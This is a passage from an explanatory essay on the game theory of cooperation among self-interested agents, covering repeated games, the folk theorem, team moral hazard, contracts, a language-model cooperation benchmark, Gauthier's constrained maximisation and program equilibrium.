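If copiers make up a share x of the population and the rest are constant defectors, a copier averages 20x − (1 − x) and a defector averages 3x. Copiers do better once x is above 1/18, or about 6%. Unconditional cooperators, who lose 10 to every defector they meet, do worse than defectors at any value of x. Copiers can succeed even though pairs still form at random, because their behaviour produces assortment in who gets help.

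Unconditional cooperators can weaken this protection because they cooperate even with defectors. When no defectors are left, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as copiers, so their numbers can drift upwards. A defector who arrives later earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each copier. If unconditional cooperators make up more than 17/27 (about 63%) of the population, the defector averages more than the 20 that everyone else gets, and defection spreads again. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the broader claim stated in its title.

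Conditional cooperators must also survive competition from each other. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) considers a conjecture that many kinds of reciprocal strategy can withstand evolutionary pressure, but fewer will last when they compete among themselves.

Unconditional cooperators have the advantage when agents make mistakes. If one of them defects by accident, the pair's total falls from 4 to 2 in that round and returns to 4 in the next. If one of two copiers defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. Their total stays at 2 per round until another mistake, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. Over a very long game with rare mistakes, two copiers spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation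 and a quarter in mutual defection. Each averages 1 per round, half of what each would get if both cooperated unconditionally.

A copier can limit this damage by sometimes forgiving. If it cooperates after a defection with probability g, a cycle of retaliation lasts about 1/g rounds on average. But a constant defector receives help in a share g of rounds and so earns 3g per round, compared with the 2 it could earn from mutual cooperation. In a long game, g therefore has to stay below 2/3 for cooperation to earn more than constant defection. At g = 1/3, a mistake leads to about three rounds of retaliation on average, and a constant defector earns 1 per round.

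## Cooperation from self-interest: repetition, reputation and contracts

An agent that cares only about itself can have good reason to copy its partner's moves if it expects to meet that partner again and cares how those later meetings turn out. Two individualists may therefore treat each other just as two collectivists would.

### How patient an individualist must be

Suppose two players repeat the donation game indefinitely, and both follow a trigger strategy, in which they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Each player values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1 and measures the player's patience. The factor d can also be the probability that there will be a next round.

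If neither ever defects, each player's payoffs are worth:

(b − c) + d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − d)

A player who defects gets b at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − d) is at least b, which simplifies to:

d ≥ c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for d is 1/3. At d = 1/2, cooperation is worth 4 and defection is worth 3. At d = 0.2, cooperation is worth only 2.5, so an individualist defects. The threat to defect forever is credible because a player whose partner always defects gains nothing by cooperating.

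The same strategy works in the public goods game. When everyone contributes, each player gets k per round. A player who keeps its unit gains 1 − k/n in that round, but everyone then stops contributing, and it loses k − 1 in every later round. The threat deters it when:

d/(1 − d) × (k − 1) ≥ 1 − k/n

Rearranging gives:

d ≥ (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

### Why the thresholds match

Both patience thresholds equal the altruism weights found earlier, and in the donation game the assortment threshold is also c/b. The assortment threshold matches in the public goods game too, at least while cooperators are rare, according to a formula in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014).

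| Quantity | Donation game | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight, w | c/b | (n − k) / (k(n − 1)) |
| Patience, d | c/b | (n − k) / (k(n − 1)) |
| Assortment, r | c/b | (n − k) / (k(n − 1)) |

The thresholds match because w, d and r each measure how much of the benefit to others counts for the giver. In the donation game, an altruist values the other player's benefit, b, at w × b. A patient player whose partner copies its moves gets b back in the next round, which is worth d × b now. With assortment r, cooperators are more likely than defectors to receive help, which is worth an extra r × b on average.

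The match depends on each choice adding a fixed amount to everyone's payoff. In the dilemma where a lone cooperator gets −5, two players with an altruism weight of 1/7 have no reason to abandon mutual cooperation, but trigger strategies still require a patience of at least 1/3 to sustain cooperation.

Altruists and individualists with the same threshold also behave differently. An altruist above the threshold cooperates in the donation game even with a partner who always defects, while a patient individualist cooperates only if it expects its partner to respond. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, distinguish the temptation to exploit a cooperator from the temptation to defect to avoid risk. They find that repeated dealings and reputation weaken only the temptation to exploit, whereas kinship weakens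 both.

### The folk theorem and its catch

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated donation game no matter how patient the players are, because neither gains by cooperating if each expects the other always to defect. Many other arrangements are also equilibria, according to the folk theorem.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it roughly as follows. Take any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than the lowest level to which the others could hold it. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game gives them those payoffs. In the donation game that lowest level is 0, which a player can secure by always defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, sufficiently patient players could settle on any of these patterns:

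| Pattern | Row's average | Column's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Row always cooperates, Column every other round | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Both cooperate one round in ten | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the lopsided pattern, Row accepts the bad deal because Column would otherwise stop cooperating altogether, leaving Row with nothing. Boyd and colleagues argue more generally that repeated dealings combined with rewards and punishments can stabilise almost any behaviour, including spite. Showing that cooperation is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that individualists will reach it. Collectivists don't have this problem in the donation game.

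The threats also have to be credible. In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, everyone punishes a defector as harshly as possible forever, even if this hurts the punishers. The economist James Friedman avoided this problem by having players return to an equilibrium of the single game, as the trigger strategies above do. Fudenberg and Maskin show that harsher punishments can be credible if they are temporary and players also punish anyone who fails to carry them out. With more than two players, they add a condition that lets players reward the punishers. A group whose members always receive equal payoffs fails this condition, because it can't reward the punishers without also rewarding the player they punished.

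### When everyone knows the last round

Trigger strategies fail if both players know exactly when the game will end. In a ten-round game, neither player can be punished for defecting in the last round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two collectivists would cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 20 each, but two individualists who reason this way earn nothing.

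People in experiments often cooperate for much of such a game. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain how self-interested players could do the same. Suppose Row is an ordinary individualist, but Column thinks there is a small chance that Row is a copier who can't play any other way.

If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Row reveals that it isn't a copier. The backward reasoning then applies, so both earn nothing in the remaining rounds. While many rounds remain, Row does better by copying, because defecting would gain it 1 immediately but lose it the benefits of future cooperation.

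Column also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose 100 rounds remain and Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is a copier. Column could cooperate until Row defects, then defect from then on. This strategy earns 200 if Row is a copier and loses at most 1 otherwise, so it earns at least 19 on average.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the chance of a copier but not on the length of the game. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, by their formula, all the defection falls in the last 53 rounds if that chance is 10%, and in the last 503 if it is 1%. These figures assume that the players don't settle on an equilibrium that another equilibrium would improve on. The limits are loose, since in one of their examples defection should occur only in the final round.

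Row and Column can still cooperate when Column knows that Row isn't a copier, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will keep pretending to be one in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column will pretend to be deceived because Column does better that way. A slight doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*.

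Andreoni and Miller tested the explanation with human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict their behaviour well. The explanation implies that a few real reciprocators can lead many selfish people to cooperate, because others can't tell the two groups apart.

However, the result depends on which kind of irrational partner the players suspect they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that varying this suspicion can produce essentially any outcome that the folk theorem allows. A small chance of meeting a copier favours cooperation, but replacing the copier with someone who insists on the lopsided pattern could favour that pattern instead.

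### Mistakes in large groups

Occasional mistakes do much more damage to trigger strategies in large groups. Suppose each player tries to contribute to a public good but fails 1% of the time. The chance of a round without mistakes is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, with four players and 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, with 64. If any failure ends cooperation forever, cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average with four players and about two with 64.

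The prospect of an early breakdown also makes the future less valuable. If p is the chance of a round without mistakes, patience must satisfy:

d × p ≥ (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

With a multiplier of 2, this raises the required patience from 0.33 to 0.35 for four players and from 0.49 to 0.94 for 64. Above 70 players, the required patience is more than 1, so this strategy can't sustain contributions. The altruism threshold doesn't change, because an altruist doesn't stop contributing when someone else makes a mistake.

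A group can tolerate a few failures before it stops contributing, but members can then defect on purpose. If a group of 64 players overlooks up to two missing contributions, a member who expects at most one accidental failure can withhold its own contribution without consequences.

In Boyd and colleagues' model of contingent cooperation, hunter-gatherers live in bands of 10 to 50 and cooperate as long as enough others in the band did so last time. A strategy that requires most of the band to cooperate is very unlikely to spread when it is rare. A more tolerant strategy, which requires fewer cooperators, can spread if relatedness is at the high end of the available estimates, but cooperators then remain a minority. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that in earlier models, cooperation was unlikely in groups larger than about 10 unless relatedness was very high.

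Part of the difficulty is that withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group, including those who cooperated. Boyd and colleagues conclude that punishing only the people who fail to cooperate explains high levels of human cooperation better than withdrawing cooperation from the whole group. This kind of punishment works only if group members can identify who failed to cooperate.

### When nobody can see who worked

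A team may be able to see what it produced without knowing how hard each member worked. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in a paper first circulated as Holmstrom (1981), *Moral Hazard in Teams*. (Moral hazard is the temptation to slack when others bear part of the cost.)

Suppose ten people work together and their output equals their total effort. A member who supplies effort e bears a personal burden of e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Extra effort benefits the team until the burden it adds equals the output it adds, which happens at e = 1. If everyone supplies 1, output is 10, the total burden is 5 and the team's surplus is 5.

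If they share the output equally, a member who adds one unit receives only a tenth of it. An individualist therefore stops at e = 0.1. Total output is 1, the total cost is 0.05 and the surplus is 0.95. A larger team does hardly any better:

| Members | Effort each | Surplus with equal shares | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

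Collectivists would each supply 1 without any special pay rule, because they count the whole output and not just their own share. Partial concern helps but doesn't achieve the best result. In the team of ten, members with an altruism weight of 1/3 each supply 0.4 and together produce a surplus of 3.2. A commune that divides its income equally is this kind of team, although real communes have other ways to encourage work.

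Repetition can also help if output depends only on effort. Ten members who all supply 1 get 0.5 each after effort costs. A member who cuts its effort to 0.1 gets 0.905 that day, but if everyone then reduces their effort to 0.1, it gets only 0.095 a day from then on. Members with a patience of at least 1/2 therefore gain nothing by cutting their effort. If luck also affects output, a bad harvest can look like slacking, and members may cut their effort in response even though no one slacked.

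### Why no way of dividing the output works

Instead of sharing output equally, a team could pay some members more, or fine everyone when output is low and give the fines to one person. Holmström proved that a pay rule can't produce efficient effort in the equilibrium of a one-off game if it depends only on total output and always pays out exactly what the team produces. Border (2004) gives the full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*.

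The argument starts by supposing that some rule gets all ten members to supply an effort of 1. If one member cuts its effort to 0.9, output falls by 0.1 and that member saves 0.095 in effort costs. To deter this, the rule must cut its pay by at least 0.095. But the team sees only that output has fallen from 10 to 9.9, and any of the ten could be responsible. The rule therefore has to cut every member's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.95 in all. A rule that pays out the whole output can't do this, because total pay falls only by the 0.1 lost in output.

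To deter a small cut in effort, total pay must generally fall by roughly n times as much as output. The proof covers pay rules with sudden jumps as well as smooth ones.

The team can fix this by giving up some of its output when it misses a target. Suppose each of the ten members gets 1 if output reaches 10, and otherwise an outsider keeps everything. If the other nine each supply 1, a member who does the same ends up with 0.5. A member who slacks saves at most 0.5 in effort but loses 1 in pay, so everyone works and the surplus is 5. In Border's version, the members receive slightly less than the full output even when they meet the target.

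This scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which everyone stays idle. If nobody else works, a member would have to supply 10 alone, at a cost of 50, to earn 1. This outcome leaves the members worse off than equal sharing would. The outsider could also profit from bribing a member to slack, because the outsider gains 9.9 if one member supplies 0.9 instead of 1.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the remedy doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. Rasmusen considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. The spared member can receive what the others lose, so no money has to leave the team, and the risk of being punished can deter slacking. Members may reasonably find this unfair, because the punishment doesn't depend on who slacked.

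Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output. They also find that American survey data are consistent with this. In Axtell (2002), *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, self-interested agents form teams because working together makes them better off, but free riding can make the teams unstable, depending on their size and how they divide their income.

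### How mediators and contracts change the game

If actions are visible, players can solve a dilemma without meeting repeatedly, for example by letting a mediator act for them. In the donation game, the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but will defect for a player who delegates alone. If Row expects Column to delegate, Row gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by refusing. If Row expects Column to refuse and defect, Row does no worse by delegating, since the mediator will also defect.

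A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 would also make it the better choice. If both cooperate, neither pays. The contract has to bind both players before they act, because talk alone leaves defection the better choice in a social dilemma.

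### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using language models told to maximise their own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. The models played four games:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma
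- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns
- the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price

Nearly every combination of models met in every game, three times each, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

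With repetition, models played the same partners and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, their partners changed every round, but they could see each new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's past partners. The chance of another round was 0.8, well above the 1/2 that trigger strategies need to sustain cooperation in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a scheme, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winner.

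The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result of a 1,000-step simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | All games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
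| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 17% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, their explanations most often cited their own payoff and what the other players would rationally do. Concern for the group had little influence on their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of cooperation from self-interest.

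Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, given enough patience and, for reputation, enough information about the past, but note that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. Theory alone therefore would not have predicted the differences in the table, which come from how the models played. The averages are uncertain, especially for repetition (59%, plus or minus 14 points), so the ranking of the best three is less certain than their advantage over having no mechanism.

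Repetition did much worse in the three-player game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is consistent with conditional cooperation being harder in larger groups. Contracts did about equally well in both. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the other players did. Mediators did worse partly because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

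The weak results for reputation are surprising. The models did worse with the fuller record, which in theory should help because it shows why a partner defected. Someone who refuses to help a known cheat looks selfish if observers see only the refusal. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

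Selection raised cooperation to nearly 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. Selection favours defectors in the one-shot donation game, but these mechanisms reduce a defector's own payoff, so selection favours cooperation instead. The simulation included only the six models, though, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open whether the mechanisms would still work with agents built for a specific purpose, such as exploiting them.

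Outcomes can also be unequal when the group's total is high. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. Both figures are very uncertain, but they show that a contract's payments can redistribute the gains as well as encourage players to cooperate.

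### What the mechanisms cost and who runs them

The scores in CoopEval don't subtract the cost of running a mechanism. Repetition needs no outside authority, though every round of punishment wastes some of the possible gains. The other mechanisms depend on somebody outside the game, or on institutions that the players have to maintain:

| Mechanism | What it requires | Who must run it |
|---|---|---|
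| Repetition | A lasting relationship and visible actions | The players, by punishing defectors |
| Reputation | Accurate records of past behaviour | Whoever collects and shares the records |
| Mediator | A public plan that the mediator will follow | A third party the players trust |
| Contract | Proof of what each player did, and payoffs they can transfer | A court or another enforcer |
| Team target | A reliable measure of total output | An outsider who can keep the output |

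A mechanism for producing cooperation is worth having only if it costs less than the surplus it adds. In the team of ten, moving from the effort members choose under equal sharing to full effort raises the surplus by 4.05, or about 0.4 per member. If supervision costs 0.5 per member, the team does better by accepting some slacking. Collectivists avoid this cost, provided they know what to do and can trust each other to do it.

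Helping a group cooperate can also harm people outside it. In the Traveller's Dilemma, the players are sellers who cooperate by keeping their prices high. This makes the sellers better off as a group, but their customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support this kind of collusion.

None of these mechanisms helps individualists who will never meet again and have no records, mediator or court to rely on. Such individualists would need another way to make a promise believable, such as changing their dispositions so that they would actually keep it.

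## Choosing to be a reliable cooperator

The philosopher David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers. The first farmer's corn is ripe today and the second's will be ripe tomorrow, so each could use the other's help. But the second farmer expects the first not to return the favour once his own harvest is in, so he refuses to help. Both lose their crops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves before the other.

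With b = 3 and c = 1, a farmer who has already received help has gained 3 and would lose 1 by returning the favour. If the two farmers will never deal with each other again and no one else will hear of it, only an enforceable contract could give him a selfish reason to do so. Two collectivists would bring in both harvests and get 2 each. Without a contract, two individualists can match them only if the farmer who is helped first is someone who returns favours and the other can see that he is.

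### Constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest is a reason to become a reliable cooperator. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that gives it the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser does the same, except in dilemmas where both players would gain from cooperating, when it cooperates if it expects the other player to do so and defects otherwise. It still cares only about its own payoff, but it gives up the chance to get 3 instead of 2 by betraying a partner who trusts it. In return, other constrained maximisers cooperate with it.

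If everyone could read everyone else's disposition perfectly, constrained agents would earn 2 from each other, and straightforward agents would earn nothing from anyone. Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly reliably but sometimes get them wrong.

Suppose half the population is constrained and pairs form at random. Two constrained agents recognise each other, and so cooperate, with probability 0.8. A straightforward agent deceives a constrained one with probability r. In all other cases both players defect. The average payoffs are:

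Constrained: 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × r × 1 = 0.8 − 0.5r

Straightforward: 0.5 × r × 3 = 1.5r

Being constrained pays only while r is below 0.4.

| Chance of deception, r | Constrained | Straightforward | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Deception raises the population average, because each successful deception takes 1 from one player and gives 3 to another. It harms the group later if agents switch to whichever disposition earns more, because everyone gets nothing once everyone is straightforward.

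The limit on r also depends on how many agents are constrained. If 90% of the population is constrained, being constrained is the better choice while r is below about 0.51. If only 10% is, r has to be below about 0.13, because constrained agents meet each other so rarely that a few deceptions cancel their gains. Even when every agent is constrained, they average 1.6 each, less than the 2 that collectivists get, because one pair in five fails to recognise each other.

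*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, where one constrained agent trusts another that fails to trust it back. In the donation game, this doesn't change the average payoff. If each agent independently recognises the other 80% of the time, each gives help 80% of the time and receives it 80% of the time, and still earns 1.6 on average. But in the earlier dilemma, where a lone cooperator gets −5, such accidents cut the average payoff when two constrained agents meet to 0.96. Being constrained is then advantageous only while r is below 0.12.

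### The sensible knave and the blusher

Hume had already described the hardest case for this argument, the "sensible knave". He agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, so he generally follows the rule but breaks it whenever he can safely gain by doing so. In the model, a knave is a straightforward maximiser who is good at deception. At r = 0.6, knaves earn 0.9 and honest people earn 0.5.

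Hume replied that knaves tend to overreach and get caught, and that they give up the peace of mind that honest people value. The first reply amounts to saying that r is low. The second changes the payoffs. If guilt from betraying a partner would lower someone's payoff by more than 1, their best choice is to cooperate with a trusting partner. Such a person avoids guilt for their own sake and doesn't have to care about the group.

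The economist Robert Frank combined the two replies by arguing that feelings such as guilt are useful because other people can see them. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models tastes that develop because they commit people to actions that will later seem unattractive. Blushing may give away a person's lies, but being known to blush helps that person in situations that require trust. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes two of Frank's examples. In the first, two friends want to open a restaurant, but the cook could overstate the cost of food and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each can see that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can go ahead. In the second, a farmer wants to keep a neighbour's cattle out of his wheat, but suing would cost more than the damage. If he is known to have a temper, his threat to sue can be believable.

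On this account, honest people and cheats can coexist. As Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, nobody looks out for cheats when everyone is honest, so cheats thrive. When cheats are common, honest people take more trouble to find each other. Suppose a cooperator in the donation game can give up 0.1 of its payoff to learn for certain whether a partner is a cheat, and can then refuse to help. Checking saves the cooperator 1 whenever the partner is a cheat, so it is worthwhile only when cheats make up more than 10% of the population. Below that level cooperators stop checking and cheats multiply, while above it cooperators check and cheats earn little. The population can therefore settle at 10% cheats, with about 37% of cooperators checking. Everyone then earns about 1.7 on average, most of what a group of collectivists would get.

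This depends on feelings remaining hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, point out that if honest signals are easy for cooperators to send and hard for defectors, evolution should favour any mutation that lets defectors send them easily. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between reading others and deceiving them, which neither side is bound to win. Frank argued that evolution produces more scrutiny when being cheated does more harm. By the same reasoning, it should produce more deception when cheating brings larger gains. In the donation game, a deceived cooperator loses 1 and the deceiver gains 3, which suggests a stronger incentive to deceive than to detect.

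### How well people detect cooperators

In 1993, Frank and his colleagues Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell cooperators from defectors. Groups of three strangers talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. After talking, they predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

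Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, with just over 700 participants in total. Their first study found no sign of accurate prediction, but the combined data supported the original result. The players knew that a game was coming, so defectors had a reason to pretend. This makes the research a fair test of detecting deception, but a weaker test of how people behave in a truly isolated encounter. Some of the players already knew each other, and Sparks and colleagues suspect that several minutes of conversation between students at the same university makes people act as if their reputation is at stake.

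People were worse at spotting defectors when they had no warning of the game. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for 10 minutes, then surprised them with a one-shot dilemma. The students could not detect defectors, and gestures that an earlier study had linked to defection, such as crossing the arms or touching the face, did not predict it. Other participants watched the conversations on video. Only those who didn't know about the game beforehand came close to doing better than chance, and only when judging people of the opposite sex.

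Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, show why accurate prediction need not mean that people can read character. They filmed 94 players for a few seconds before each choice in a repeated dilemma, and 422 people around the world guessed what the players would do. Guesses were better than chance when people saw a photograph or video, but no more accurate than when they saw only the player's gender. Women cooperated more often in the first round (86% against 61%), so a stereotype was enough to improve the guesses. But a constrained maximiser needs to recognise individual defectors, and can't use a stereotype to recognise one who belongs to the more cooperative group. Guesses improved once people knew how the players had behaved in the first round, but strangers in a single encounter don't know each other's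 reputations.

Constrained maximisation also requires more than better-than-chance accuracy in judging whom to trust. When half the population is constrained, an agent earns more by being constrained only if it trusts other constrained agents more than twice as often as straightforward ones. An agent that trusts 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second judges better than chance, but would still earn more by being straightforward.

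### Programs that read each other

Computer programs could in principle be far more transparent than people. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0, so neither gains by changing programs. Two individualists therefore do as well as two collectivists in a single game, even without future meetings or a court.

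This program is fragile, because it defects against a program with the same behaviour but one extra space in its text. A more flexible program could run the other program before choosing, but if both do this, the simulations never end. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both always cooperate. A constant defector can exploit such a program only 5% of the time, earning 0.15 on average instead of 2.

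The philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier written programs of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of a constrained maximiser cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. He also wrote a "reciprocal cooperator" that does equally well in most pairings but exploits unconditional cooperators. With the payoffs used here, it gets 3 instead of 2 when paired with an unconditional cooperator, and the pair's combined payoff falls from 4 to 2. An individualist choosing between the two programs would therefore prefer the reciprocal cooperator whenever unconditional cooperators are present, even though the group does worse.

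Transparency also doesn't determine which outcome the players reach. Tennenholtz proved a result much like the folk theorem, so two programs could still end up in the lopsided pattern that gives Row 0.5 and Column 2.5, or in mutual defection.

### Binding oneself to fight

In *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the argument to a group whose members may have to die for it. Barbarians who expect a reward in the afterlife attack a country of rational people. Each citizen would rather be a civilian than a soldier, so it seems that nobody will fight and the barbarians will win. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a community of AIs that can rewrite their own code. They agree to choose soldiers by a lottery that none of them can predict. Before the draw, each changes its code so that it will fight as effectively as possible if selected,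 even if that means dying.

Suppose there are 100 agents, and victory requires 10 soldiers, chosen by lot, all of whom will die. To each agent, surrender is worth 0, living in freedom is worth 10, and dying in battle is worth −20. Before the draw, the plan to fight is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to each agent, so even an agent that cares about nobody else prefers it to surrender. After the draw, a selected agent would rather desert, but it has already removed that option.

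An agent could do even better by staying out of the lottery while the others entered, so binding oneself is itself a social dilemma. Agents with visible code can solve this if each binds itself only when all the others do. An agent that refuses then gets 0 instead of 7. But this rule is as fragile as a trigger strategy in a large group. With a 1% failure rate per agent, all 100 agents bind themselves only about 37% of the time.

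Yudkowsky accepts that people can't read each other's code, but he replies that real dilemmas usually involve reputations, that most people care about others to some degree, and that a society can create incentives. Before a lottery to choose soldiers, its members could agree to give those chosen drugs for courage and to shoot deserters, because that policy gives each member the best chance of survival. These are good reasons to expect a human community to defend itself, but they rely on enforcement or on concern for others. Purely self-interested agents bind themselves without either only in the version with AIs.

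He also thinks the right theory of rational choice makes rewriting code unnecessary, because a rational agent would do whatever it would have committed itself to do. Many philosophers reject that view.

### When the moment comes

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two main steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, because this brings the highest payoff an agent can realistically get. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics mostly attack the second step. After Hume's first farmer has his harvest in, he would be better off by one unit of payoff if he stayed at home instead of helping his neighbor, even though he benefited from being trustworthy yesterday.

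In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered the theory that each person should try to make their own life go as well as possible. Someone who is purely self-interested may fare worse than someone with other motives, for example because nobody trusts them. If so, the theory implies that they should not be purely self-interested. Parfit did not think this refutes the theory, because its aim is for the person's life to go well, and being purely self-interested is only a means to that.

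But he denied that every action resulting from a useful disposition is rational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does under its influence isn't. Similarly, it could be rational to become someone who keeps promises, but irrational to keep a particular promise.

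The philosophical dispute over whether keeping one's word is rational affects the group's outcome only when an agent can reconsider at the last moment. If the agent would then decide that keeping its word is irrational and defect, anyone who foresees this won't trust it in the first place. An agent therefore needs something that holds it to its word, such as fixed code or a strong emotion. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that emotions don't rescue constrained maximisation, because Frank's account is itself a version of that theory and has the same faults.

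Franssen also objects that the argument may work only for a single rational agent entering a population that follows simple rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, the best choice depends on what the others choose. With a recognition rate of 0.8 and r = 0.2, a constrained agent gets 1.6 when everyone else is constrained, and a straightforward agent gets 0.6. When everyone else is straightforward, a constrained agent loses 0.2 and a straightforward agent gets 0. Being constrained is the better choice only if more than a sixth of the population already is, so individualists choosing their dispositions face a problem much like Hi-Lo.

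The ability to commit, which makes promises believable, also makes extortion possible. Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb that would kill them both and becomes disposed to carry out his threats. He can then force the other to work for him. A collectivist would have no reason to use the ability this way.

### Telling three kinds of cooperator apart

An agent may cooperate because it pays at that moment, because it has bound itself, or because it values what the group gets. Call these the imitator, the bound agent and the collectivist. With a trusted partner and a long future ahead, all three cooperate. They come apart in less comfortable situations:

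| Situation | Imitator | Bound agent | Collectivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, secret donation game with a trustworthy partner | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Donation game with a certain defector | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Named in advance as one of the 10 soldiers | Refuses | Refuses to bind itself | Fights |
| Benefit b falls to 0.5 after both promise to cooperate | Defects | Depends on the promise | Defects |

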